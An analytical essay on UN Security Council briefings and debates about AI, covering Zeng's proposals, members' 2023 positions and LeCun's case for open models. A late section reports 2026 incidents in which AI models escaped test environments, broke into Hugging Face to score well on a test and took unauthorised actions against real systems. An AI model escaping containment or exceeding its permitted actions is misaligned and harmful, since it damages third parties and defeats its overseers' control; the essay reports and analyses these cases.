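The proposal for a Council working group came closest to revival in March 2026, when Security Council Report recommended an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security. One or more interested members could start it with broad support from others, without a resolution, a presidential statement or full consensus. Britain started a similar group on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany and others started one on climate in 2020. The group on civilians meets mainly before the Council renews a mission's mandate. UN officials brief it on the dangers to civilians, and members use what they learn in the negotiations. A group on technology could work the same way, with the UN's disarmament office organising the meetings and scientists and companies among the speakers.

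This plan avoids the need for agreement by giving up formal status. Members that dislike the group can stay away, and its conclusions do not represent the Council. That may be acceptable for Zeng's purpose, since he wanted a source of advice more than a new authority. The harder problem is that the members who most need persuading are also the most likely to be absent.

The need Zeng identified remains. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published in September 2026, lists the lack of "structured access to technical expertise" first among the gaps in the Council's handling of AI. It advises against waiting for a dedicated body, because the permanent members do not have the consensus to create one, and recommends regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing expert bodies. The working group Zeng proposed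 would have needed that same consensus.

### Zeng and the Chinese delegation

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke later in the same meeting. Like Zeng, he wanted "AI for good", a central role for the UN and human control over machines that can kill. Zeng's closing phrase, "a shared future for all", also resembles the Chinese government's slogan of a community with a shared future for humankind.

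Zhang also worried about losing control of AI. He said that it must not run away "like a wild horse" and that people must be able to press a "pause button at critical moments". But he did not mention extinction or superintelligence. Most of the risks he named were more familiar, such as false information, lost jobs and misuse by terrorists.

Zeng went further than Zhang on weapons. He wanted to stop AI-enabled weapons from spreading and insisted that humans make the decisions about nuclear weapons. Zhang opposed "autonomous machine killing" and the use of AI to seek military hegemony, but did not mention nuclear weapons, which China possesses. Zhang's wording does not rule out AI-enabled weapons for a state that regards its own defence policy as responsible.

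The two also differed on politics. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological progress of others, and he wanted each state to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. Zeng criticised no government and asked for a common framework. Their views on the Council's role were closer. Zhang suggested that it could carry out "in-depth studies" of AI in conflict situations. A group like the one Zeng proposed could have done this work, but Zhang did not propose a body for it.

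These differences support Zeng's description of his views as personal, at least on extinction, but they do not show that he was in conflict with his government. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published his text, including the extinction warning, the day after the meeting, so the authorities evidently did not object to it.

### Later roles and positions

Zeng later joined a UN expert group outside the Council. Profiles such as Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* list him as a member of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres set up three months after the briefing. The body did not come from Zeng's proposal, as Guterres had announced the plan in his speech to the Council. It advised the Secretary-General on governing AI in general, whereas Zeng had wanted a group to help Council members with their decisions. Zeng has also become the founding dean of the Beijing Institute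 of AI Safety and Governance.

In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* printed excerpts from Zeng's interview with a commentator of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. He now described superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop its own consciousness. He doubted that it could be given human values in the usual way, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind of answers those people rated highly. His ideal was a system that develops empathy and altruism by itself instead of obeying rules from outside.

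This is his most developed answer to the problem he raised in 2023, that a superintelligence has no reason to protect people. It is hard to test, because the system's makers would have to tell real concern for people from a convincing imitation. A system that forms its own morality might also decide that humans matter little, and Zeng himself asked what would happen if superintelligence turned out "super-malevolent".

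Zeng sounded calmer about the near term than he had in the Council. He said developers could handle problems such as disinformation and leaks of private data by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. For the long term he still wanted an international institution, and he pointed to the General Assembly's new scientific panel and global dialogue as work to build on. He also said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and that it was better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible mistake.

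## How the fifteen members answered in July 2023

After Clark and Zeng spoke, all fifteen Council members made statements. The day before, Security Council Report had predicted that they would disagree about whether the Council was the right forum for AI. They did, but only Russia questioned why the meeting was taking place. The other members disagreed about how much the Council should do, and few proposed a specific task for it.

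### What they said about the Council's role

The table sorts the statements in the UN Security Council record by what each member said about the Council itself. Several members spoke only about the UN in general, without asking the Council to do anything.

| Position on the Council's role | Members |
|---|---|
| It should watch AI and anticipate threats | Albania, Malta, Switzerland |
| It should study AI in conflicts or use AI in its own work | China, Japan |
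| AI concerns the Council, but no specific task | Ecuador, United Kingdom |
| It should keep discussing when and how to act on misuse | United States |
| The whole UN membership should lead | Brazil, Ghana |
| No stated view on the Council's role | France, Gabon, Mozambique, United Arab Emirates |
| No convincing reason to discuss AI there | Russia |

Malta argued for the most active Council role. Its ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, said the Council "must push for strong AI governance" and had an "important anticipatory role", which meant following developments closely and dealing with threats in good time. Switzerland also wanted the Council to monitor AI "proactively", but said the General Assembly's work on the legal framework should guide it. Albania listed standards for state behaviour, the application of international law and risk assessment, and said this "provides a role for the Security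 Council". None of the three said who would do the monitoring. The Council has no AI specialists on its staff, and no member proposed asking the Secretary-General for regular reports.

China suggested the "in-depth studies" of AI in conflict situations mentioned earlier. Japan wanted the Council to consider how AI could make its own decisions and working methods more efficient and transparent. It also saw uses for AI in early warning, in checking whether states apply sanctions, and in countering disinformation about peace operations. Proposals like Japan's were the least controversial kind, because they involve using AI as a tool and restrict nobody.

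Many other members praised similar uses. Switzerland reported that its federal institute of technology in Zurich was building a prototype analysis tool for the UN's crisis centre. Gabon warned that the benefits of technology in a peacekeeping mission could disappear when the troops leave, unless local people have learned to make and run the systems. Ghana claimed that using AI to gauge Libyans' reactions to policies had "facilitated the peace", and cited Libya's better position in the 2022 Global Peace Index as evidence. This evidence is weak because Libya's warring parties had signed a ceasefire in October 2020, which probably improved the country's ranking more than AI did.

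Cleverly, speaking for Britain, said members were there "because AI will affect the work of the Council". He mentioned deterrence, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction, but he did not repeat the concept note's suggestion that the Council take account of AI in its mandates and resolutions. The partners he listed were all other bodies, such as UNESCO, the G20 and the Council of Europe. Ecuador called the "robotization of conflicts" an existential challenge that the Council could not neglect, but it did not propose a task for the Council either.

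The American deputy ambassador, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, welcomed further Council discussion, including of "when and how to take action" if governments or other groups misuse AI to undermine peace. His wording implies that the Council may sometimes have to act, but he did not say what kind of misuse would be serious enough, which left the United States free to decide case by case.

Brazil argued that it was "premature" to see AI primarily as a matter of peace and security, because developers had created it mostly for civilian purposes and its peaceful uses would probably affect societies most. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, warned against "overly" securitising the subject, or treating it mainly as a security threat. He considered the General Assembly the best place for a long-term discussion, but wanted the Council to stay vigilant and be ready to respond to incidents involving AI.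 Ghana likewise said that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", while encouraging the Council to do more with digital technology in peacekeeping.

France called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" and looked to the Summit of the Future, planned for 2024, to draw up standards. Gabon wanted the UN to develop rules with proper controls. The United Arab Emirates left the rules to member states, and Mozambique proposed a treaty. These four evidently thought AI mattered to international security, but their statements do not show what they wanted the Council to do about it.

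### Treaties, declarations and the fear of too many rules

Mozambique made the most unusual proposal. According to the verbatim record, its deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states would have to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. The UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, instead reports that he said such evidence already exists and called for an agreement because of it. The verbatim record is the better guide to Mozambique's position.

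Gonçalves did not explain what evidence would be credible or who would judge it. This matters because people who fear extinction from AI argue that decisive evidence may come too late to negotiate a treaty, which can take years. Gonçalves said that some models had shown abilities beyond "the understanding and control of their creators", and he mentioned possible catastrophe. Those remarks could suggest that the condition was already nearly met. The proposal is still notable because it made a state's support for a treaty depend on a question that researchers can investigate.

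Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, wanted a legally binding international framework without delay, and said that ethical principles were indispensable but insufficient. He also raised what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither Clark nor Zeng had used the term. Pérez Loose asked how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He compared the researchers' worry with the questions Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced, but did not say how a treaty could require alignment when nobody had a reliable way to achieve it.

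On weapons, Ecuador wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous systems that people cannot sufficiently control, and Malta also called for a ban. Switzerland supported a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions. France and Japan preferred continuing the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Those talks work by consensus, so a single country can hold them up. Ghana worried about an arms race, because a state might want such weapons to lose fewer soldiers, and its rivals would then try to cancel out the advantage, as they had with nuclear weapons. It therefore suggested that states voluntarily tell one another about their AI-enabled systems and policies.

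The United States promoted its own political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy, released earlier that year. The declaration would make military AI accountable to a human chain of command and commit states to reducing unintended bias and accidents. DeLaurentis asked all UN members to endorse it. States could join it more easily than Ecuador's framework, but they could also ignore it more easily, because a political declaration has no legal force.

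China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for a "pause button", better testing of AI throughout its life cycle, and a duty on leading companies to make clear who is responsible for their systems. He did not say who would control the button. Since he wanted each country to govern AI in its own way, he most likely meant that each government would control the systems on its own territory. In that case, a pause in one country would not affect a dangerous system in another.

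Zhang's attack on exclusive clubs was about access to technology. He named no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. DeLaurentis also named no country when he said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) opened with this American warning and Zhang's line about AI becoming a "runaway horse".

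The UAE worried most about overregulation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said that overly rigid rules could hold back research in emerging countries, which need flexibility to develop. But he had begun by urging states to agree on common rules "before it is too late", including ways to stop AI tools from promoting hatred and disinformation. These aims are compatible if the international rules cover only a few serious harms. The UAE also had a commercial interest in light regulation, since a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi had released its own large language model that spring.

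Russia wanted states to lead on regulation and said that governments had lagged behind the private sector for too long. But it strongly opposed any "supranational oversight bodies" for AI, which put it at odds with Guterres, who had just welcomed calls for a new UN entity. It also rejected attempts by one country to impose its norms on others. Russia offered its own industry's code of ethics as a model. The code imposes no legal obligations, so it would not by itself close the gap between governments and the private sector.

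### A shared worry about disinformation

Disinformation was the worry that members shared most widely. Every member except Brazil and Ecuador mentioned false or misleading information, though Russia did so mainly to accuse others. Later in 2023, at an Arria-formula meeting on AI, a British spokesperson called disinformation a "common concern" of the July session (Woodifield, in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*).

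Members agreed on the problem but not on who was responsible. France cited "massive disinformation campaigns" in Mali and the Central African Republic, and others accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, responded by accusing Western intelligence services of manipulating the algorithms that determine what people see on social networks. He also called Meta an "extremist company" for allowing posts that urged killing Russians, and concluded that the main source of danger was "unscrupulous champions of AI" in the so-called advanced democracies.

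An international rule against AI-generated disinformation would have to define disinformation, and these exchanges show how hard it would be for the Council to agree on a definition. France and Russia could both have voted for a paragraph condemning disinformation, each believing that the paragraph referred to the other's conduct.

### How much they took from Clark and Zeng

Twelve of the fifteen members thanked the two specialists. Brazil, China, France, Gabon, Ghana, Switzerland and the United States did so by name, and Ecuador, Japan, Mozambique, Russia and the UAE did so without naming them. Malta thanked only the presidency and the Secretary-General. Britain's national statement did not mention the specialists, although Cleverly had thanked each of them from the chair.

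Far fewer members used anything that the specialists had said. Only three attributed a point to them:

- Switzerland cited both by name.
- Russia drew a general conclusion from what it called the briefers' "assessments".
- Albania grouped them with the Secretary-General and other speakers when it said that AI had found uses in almost every sector.

Ten members thanked them and went no further.

Even Switzerland's representative, Baeriswyl, cited Clark loosely. She called for a common framework for governments, businesses, civil society and researchers, and said that Clark had made this need "very clear". Clark had asked for AI to become a shared project across society, but the framework was Baeriswyl's addition, and she did not mention his proposal for better testing. She quoted Zeng's sentence about AI never pretending to be human word for word, but gave it a wider meaning. Zeng had objected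 to chatbots that mislead their users, and she used his words to introduce a general demand for ethical and inclusive AI with clear lines of responsibility.

Polyanskiy, speaking for Russia, said the specialists' briefings gave the impression that AI was at an early stage and that much more about it was unknown than known. He therefore saw no obvious reason to hold the discussion in the Security Council. His impression had a basis in the briefings, since Clark had said that developers do not understand their systems and Zeng thought that some solutions could take decades. But both had drawn the opposite conclusion from his. Clark wanted governments to build up their expertise because so much was unknown, and Zeng wanted the Council to set an example. Whether it is wiser to leave a poorly understood technology to scientists for the time being or to start preparing early depends on how much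 damage a late response would allow, which Polyanskiy did not discuss.

Several members made points similar to those in the briefings without crediting them. China wanted AI to be evaluated throughout its life cycle, and Albania said that even the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how they produce their results. Both ideas were common in 2023, and delegations usually write most of a statement before the meeting, so the similarity is poor evidence that the briefings influenced them. Writing statements in advance also helps to explain why so few members cited the specialists. The low count shows that the briefings barely changed what members said that morning, but not whether diplomats remembered them later.

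Guterres had more success than Clark or Zeng. Ecuador shared his concern about linking AI to nuclear weapons, and France, Ghana and Switzerland looked forward to his forthcoming policy paper, the New Agenda for Peace. He had given members a UN process they could endorse briefly. Clark's proposal was mostly a matter for national governments, and Zeng's working group would have required members to take a position on the Council's role, on which they disagreed.

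### Chatbots in the Council chamber

Two members read out text that a chatbot had written. França Danese opened Brazil's statement with a paragraph on AI's promise and dangers, then revealed that ChatGPT had written all of it. He said that the text contained "conceptual imprecisions" but showed how sophisticated such tools had become. His main point was that if even the best researchers could not assess the full effects of AI, diplomats should begin by admitting how little they knew. He also warned that a system's results depend on the data people feed into it, so human oversight remains essential.

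Polyanskiy had asked a chatbot he did not name whether AI was a threat to international peace and security. It answered that AI could pose "certain threats", listing cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, but could also have a positive effect. Polyanskiy then said that attempts to connect AI in general with threats to peace were "somewhat artificial", and that artificial intelligence agreed with him.

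The text he had just read out does not support this. It lists three threats to peace and security and explains that autonomous weapons could make armed conflicts worse. Polyanskiy may have meant that a machine could produce the same generic list as the British concept note, which would make the list a poor reason for a Council meeting, but a generic list can still be true. A chatbot's answer is also weak evidence for either side, because chatbots largely reproduce what people have already written and may answer differently if the user rephrases the question.

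Mozambique, by contrast, assured the Council that only humans had written its statement. Gonçalves said the disclosure was itself a sign of anxiety about machines taking over tasks that had always required human intelligence. Members learned little about war or peace from the three performances, but they showed that by July 2023 a delegation could no longer count on listeners to assume a human author.

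### Whether the Council was the right place

The case for the Council's involvement begins with the UN Charter, which gives it primary responsibility for peace and security without limiting that responsibility to particular weapons or technologies. The International Court of Justice has read the Charter's rules on force in the same way, as Security Council Report notes in its 2026 study of technology and the Council. Under Article 34 the Council may investigate any situation that could lead to international friction. Under Article 39 it decides whether a threat to the peace exists, and it has interpreted that phrase broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, although there had been no armed attack, and it can address the consequences of software on the same basis.

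The Council also writes the mandates of most peacekeeping missions and imposes UN sanctions. No other body can do this work for it, so the Council has to respond if AI makes missions more vulnerable or sanctions easier to evade. Britain's paper for the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Concept note for the Security Council briefing* (2023), cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of all peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. This only partly answers Polyanskiy's complaint that the note contained "no concrete arguments", because the survey covered false information of every kind and the note's claims about AI's contribution mostly concerned what it could do in the future.

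Supporters of early action reply that waiting is dangerous because the security effects of a new technology may become clear only after it is in wide use, when they are harder to contain. The UAE similarly told members not to wait for a crisis. At the Council's debate in September 2025, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said that the Council must govern AI as it had once risen to meet the challenge of nuclear weapons, Newsday reported. The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because states negotiated the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in a disarmament committee in Geneva and in the General Assembly. The Council has mainly dealt with particular cases, such as North Korea's nuclear tests.

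Even a debate without a decision may have some effect. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues in *Aware but Unwired* that when states repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and elsewhere, they make opposing positions harder to defend and help form customary international law. Brazil used that phrase in July 2023. But customary law also depends on what states do and whether they believe the law requires it, so a speech about human control counts for little if the speaker's armed forces act differently.

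The first objection to the Council handling AI is that it has too few members. AI affects all 193 UN members, but 178 of them had no seat and could not speak at the July meeting. If fifteen governments make the rules, they may overlook the needs of countries that buy AI from others, and those countries would have less reason to accept the rules. This objection is stronger against the Council making rules than against it discussing AI, and Brazil and Ghana mainly used it against rule-making.

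The permanent members also have a conflict of interest, because they can veto any resolution and some of them are developing the military systems that a serious resolution would restrict. The NYU Center expects them to resist such limits. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* adds that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, while the technology changes faster than diplomats can agree. A General Assembly resolution would not be binding, but no single state could veto it.

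Treating AI as a security matter also carries a risk. Governments often accept secrecy and trade restrictions in security policy that they would reject in health or education policy. A country that depends on imported chips and software could lose access to useful technology because other countries consider that technology dangerous. Brazil did not spell out this risk, but it would give developing countries a practical reason to share Brazil's concern. It also connects França Danese's warning with China's complaint about technological barriers.

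Russia's argument about duplication is only partly convincing. Experts were already discussing autonomous weapons under the conventional weapons treaty, and a General Assembly working group was dealing with the security of information technology. Neither was responsible for examining military AI as a whole, which includes software that recommends targets for a human to approve. The Assembly did not adopt a resolution on military AI until December 2024. Russia also had a stake in the working group it defended. It introduced the Assembly's first resolution on information security in 1998 and, twenty years later, the one that created the first such working group, according to Security Council Report. This history helps explain why Russia cared about keeping the subject there, though it does not make the objection wrong.

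Most members' positions were closer than the argument over venue suggests. Brazil accepted that the Council should respond to incidents, and Switzerland accepted that the Assembly should shape the legal framework. Both could accept an arrangement in which all states write the general rules and the Council deals with particular conflicts, missions and sanctions. The main disagreement was over whether the Council should act before an incident. Malta wanted it to anticipate threats, but members would then have to agree on a forecast, and their quarrel over disinformation showed how easily they would disagree about whose AI was the threat. The Council therefore has a strong claim to deal with AI where it affects a case already before it, but a much weaker claim to set general rules for the technology.

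Security Council Report found members still divided before the September 2025 debate. Some wanted the Council to keep up with technology so that it could prevent threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia was still worried about pre-empting the results of other negotiations.

Members adopted the agenda for the July 2023 meeting without a vote, so Russia did not try to stop the discussion. The concept note had not proposed any outcome, and the Council adopted neither a resolution nor a presidential statement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the session as "No voting" in its inventory of UN activity. After the last speaker, the president thanked the "technical experts" and closed the meeting at a quarter past twelve.

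## Yann LeCun, December 2024: open models and no evidence of existential risk

Yann LeCun spoke after Guterres and before Li on 19 December 2024. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. LeCun wanted governments to help train a free AI model for the whole world and to make sure that regulation did not hold such models back. He also told the Council that there was no evidence of existential risk from current AI, whereas Zeng had warned the Council of extinction in July 2023.

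### From cultural diversity to open models

LeCun started by predicting that within a decade everyone would have a staff of AI assistants, which they would use through smartphones and smart glasses. Most of what people read would reach them through these assistants, and AI systems would eventually hold all human knowledge. Whoever trained the systems would therefore influence what people know.

He concluded that developers should train foundation models on cultural material from the whole world, in every language, and that others should then fine-tune them into many different assistants, so that every culture has some that reflect its values. According to the UN Security Council record, he said this requires the foundation models to be free and open source, and many partners to train them together in data centres around the world.

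A company can train a closed model on every language, so wide language coverage does not by itself require open models. Openness adds control, because a government or newspaper can then adapt its assistant without asking the developer. LeCun made this argument more clearly when he returned to UN headquarters in June 2026. In the transcript published in Belshaw's (2026) *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun says that no AI system is unbiased, so people need a variety of assistants just as they need a variety of newspapers.

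He also said open models would inevitably win because infrastructure software "always" ends up open source. He cited the internet and mobile networks, whose software he described as entirely open source. That was too strong, and in 2026 he himself made an exception for the iPhone. The comparison also leaves out cost. Volunteers can write and improve a program on ordinary computers, but training a foundation model requires data centres, and whoever pays for them can stop giving the models away.

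LeCun connected all this to the Council's work only near the end. He said AI would help keep the peace by spreading knowledge and economic growth, much as the printing press brought about a period of enlightenment. But printers also spread religious propaganda, and Europeans fought wars over religion for much of the two centuries after Gutenberg. Wider access to knowledge may reduce conflict in the long run, but the history of printing is poor evidence that it will do so soon.

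### Llama and the two requests

LeCun cited Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, as evidence. He said that users had downloaded it 650 million times since mid-2023 and that developers had published 85,000 models derived from it. Companies, public institutions and non-profits were fine-tuning it for farming, education, health care and other fields.

One developer may download many versions, so the download count does not measure the number of users. The derived models are better evidence that people adapt a model when they can. But LeCun did not say how many languages or countries they came from, so their number is not evidence that they represent more cultures. Meta had also trained the original models alone, so Llama was not an example of the joint training he wanted. Llama was not fully open source either. Business Insider had called Llama 2 "mostly open-source", and Llama 2's licence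 required the largest companies to ask Meta for permission.

He ended with two tasks for international cooperation:

- States should collect cultural material, provide AI supercomputers in several regions and work out how to train a free and open "universal foundation model" together.
- They should make their regulations consistent, so that nobody hinders the development and use of open-source foundation models.

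Neither request was a task for the Security Council in particular, which has no money for supercomputers and does not regulate software. The second also asked for more than consistency, because uniform rules could still restrict open models and LeCun wanted rules that did not.

In June 2026 he admitted that this message "didn't go very far" in the Council. He had also tried and failed to interest Meta's leadership in the joint model. After leaving the company, he and colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI, started Project Tapestry to build it. Each partner trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting parameters, which go into a common model, so a national library could contribute its books without handing over copies. An opening workshop in Paris in May 2026 drew people from several EU countries, Britain, India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates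 and elsewhere, and the main chip companies have joined.

This fills a gap in the briefing, which had not explained how countries could train a model together while keeping their data. But it also makes it hard for partners to tell whether someone has trained on propaganda, because they cannot see each other's data. The common model must also be good enough to attract users. LeCun said that people "will just use the best system that's around".

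### Could AI reason in December 2024?

LeCun told the Council that current AI systems "cannot really reason or plan". He added that they do not understand the physical world, have no persistent memory and cannot learn new skills as fast as humans or even animals.

The next day OpenAI presented o3, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. At the same event, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzles, announced that o3 had solved 75.7% of a set of 100 puzzles the foundation keeps private, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described the result as a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks.

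Parts of the same article support LeCun. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles, which may have helped it. The model still failed some tasks that people find easy, and ARC Prize did not consider it a general intelligence comparable to a human's. The higher score cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. LeCun was therefore right that AI learned less efficiently than people, but his broader claim that it could not really reason was doubtful a day after he made it.

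As of late 2026, that statement is wrong for mathematics and programming. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that software has checked, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun conceded some of this in his June 2026 speech. He said language models are smart in these two fields, where they can "invent new things a little bit", because a computer can check whether a program or theorem is correct. That is a good explanation for the fast progress in both fields, but "a little bit" understates that progress.

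His point about the physical world has held up better. He told the same audience that AI can pass the bar exam, but nobody has a domestic robot. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thinks language models are a dead end and expects the next advance to come from "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change and use the predictions to plan. But an AI system does not need a body to be dangerous, because banks, hospitals and power companies run on software.

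### The flood of disinformation

LeCun said, without giving figures, that people had "clearly" exaggerated when they predicted a flood of AI-generated disinformation. A few minutes earlier, Guterres had warned that realistic AI content could make truth indistinguishable from lies and that faked recordings could set off diplomatic crises. France said later in the meeting that propagandists were already using generative AI in campaigns to destabilise states. Japan, Sierra Leone and South Korea also expressed concern about disinformation.

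None of them offered figures either. Propagandists' use of AI shows that they find it convenient, but not how many people see or believe the results. LeCun could therefore be right that there had been no flood of disinformation, even if France was right about the campaigns. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare what people in each country saw and believed before and after the tools became common. A global average might hide the effect that concerned Sierra Leone, which was that disinformation could destabilise fragile societies in Africa.

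According to the verbatim record, LeCun first called the predictions of disinformation overblown. He then made a separate claim, that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even "a significantly greater threat" than search engines and textbooks. *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, conflates the two by presenting his sentence about existential risk as a comment on disinformation.

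### Guardrails and the incidents of 2026

LeCun expected AI to surpass human intelligence. In the record, the phrase "over the next decade or two" appears in his sentence about machines obeying people, but he almost certainly meant that the machines would arrive in that time. Zeng also expected superintelligence but disagreed with LeCun about whether people could control it. LeCun said that such systems would "do our bidding" within guardrails, which would shape their behaviour as inviolable laws would shape people's.

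LeCun did not say how to build guardrails that an AI system smarter than its makers could not get around. Every country's laws can be broken, so his comparison with laws describes what he hoped for without showing that it is possible.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models. They were looking for information to help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and found the four cases mentioned in the section on Clark. In those cases, its models had been attempting security exercises in test environments that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

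In September Anthropic published an assessment of the models' behaviour. They had worked alone for 10 to 34 hours in each run. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real, and published harmful software that outside systems installed. When researchers replayed parts of this case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. A third stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, though in most reruns it continued.

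LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he has "zero concerns" about such incidents (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during a test. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its four incidents.

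But a leak does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. In Anthropic's own tests, nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. The models had a narrow task and pursued it in ways that harmed other people, a small version of what Zeng feared from an AI system ordered to finish a calculation whatever the consequences.

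The incidents do not show that AI could end humanity. Anthropic found no attempts to hide what had happened, no cooperation between models and no goals beyond the exercise. The models also lacked some of the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, so the incidents provide little evidence of how well those safeguards work. They do more to weaken LeCun's comparison with search engines and textbooks, which cannot break into a company's computers. He made the comparison about the AI of 2024, but Richardson reports in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* that in June 2026 he still said language models were not dangerous because they were not yet smart.

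LeCun can reply that the superintelligent systems he has in mind will be built differently from language models, which would make the incidents poor evidence against his guardrails. But nobody has yet built such a system, so he would also have no evidence that the guardrails work. His confidence is unusual even among his closest peers. Forlini notes that Hinton and Bengio are both deeply concerned about the risks.

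### Should developers release the weights?

The best argument for open-weight models is that they limit the power of a few companies. A country that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it if a supplier raises the price, changes the answers or obeys a foreign government's order to cut off service. Hospitals can use such a model without sending patients' records abroad. Outside researchers can study its parameters and look for faults. LeCun considers concentrated power the real danger from AI, and he said in June that restricting access for security reasons was like restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

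Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines when it responded to the July attack, TechCentral.ie reported. A company that runs a model this way can examine an attack without sharing sensitive data with an outside AI provider. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying it would take "broad access to AI for every defender".

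However, releasing a model openly gives attackers the same broad access as defenders. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot see what people do with them or block a user who plans a crime. Users can also remove much of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks such systems, featured a report on GLM 5.3, which had turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update. Attackers had a head start because the browser's developers publish their code openly.

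LeCun told the Council that open-source platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones. Openness helps secure ordinary software because outsiders can find a fault, the developer can fix it and users can install the fix. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to fix, because the developer can publish a safer version but people who want the dangerous one will keep their copy.

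He has two better replies. One is that instructions are only a small part of making a weapon, so a model that supplies them adds less danger than it seems to. The other is that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first. Both replies are stronger against some types of misuse than others. Someone who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill, while a cyberattack may need little more than the software. Defenders with the same model can still lose if they take weeks to install the fix for a flaw that an attacker can exploit within hours.

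The printing-press comparison also equates every restriction with a ban. A government could let developers release most models and block only those that fail a test for severe dangers. LeCun accepted part of this approach when he told the Council that foundation models must go through "rigorous testing and red-teaming" (red-teaming means having testers try to make a model misbehave). He did not say who should judge the results or whether a bad result should prevent a release.

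How much that decision matters depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. On either estimate, withholding one model's weights delays public access to its abilities by only months, unless every capable developer withholds theirs too. LeCun's prediction that open models will dominate has not come true at the frontier, where closed models still lead.

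### Meta's change of course

Meta, which LeCun had presented to the Council as the leader in open models, has since become less consistent about openness. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, unlike Llama. It said it hoped to open later versions, according to The Next Web (2026). In August it returned to open models with a smaller series, Glimmer, trained to imitate Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) saw commercial and political motives for the return. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness would set it apart from them and give it an argument for government support against Chinese competitors.

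On 15 October Meta released the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two powerful desktop computers can run it. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use. Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights and reported that it met the company's own thresholds for release. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

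Meta now decides for each model whether to release it openly, which is a more cautious policy than the one LeCun recommended to the Council. It also shows the weakness of relying on a company for a public resource, because Meta can decide at any time not to release its next model.

### Was he promoting his employer's product?

LeCun praised Meta by name in the Council, cited its product's success and asked for rules that would have helped the company. He also mentioned smart glasses, which Meta sells. He named no drawback of Meta's approach, whereas Clark, who also had a conflict of interest, had warned governments about companies like his own.

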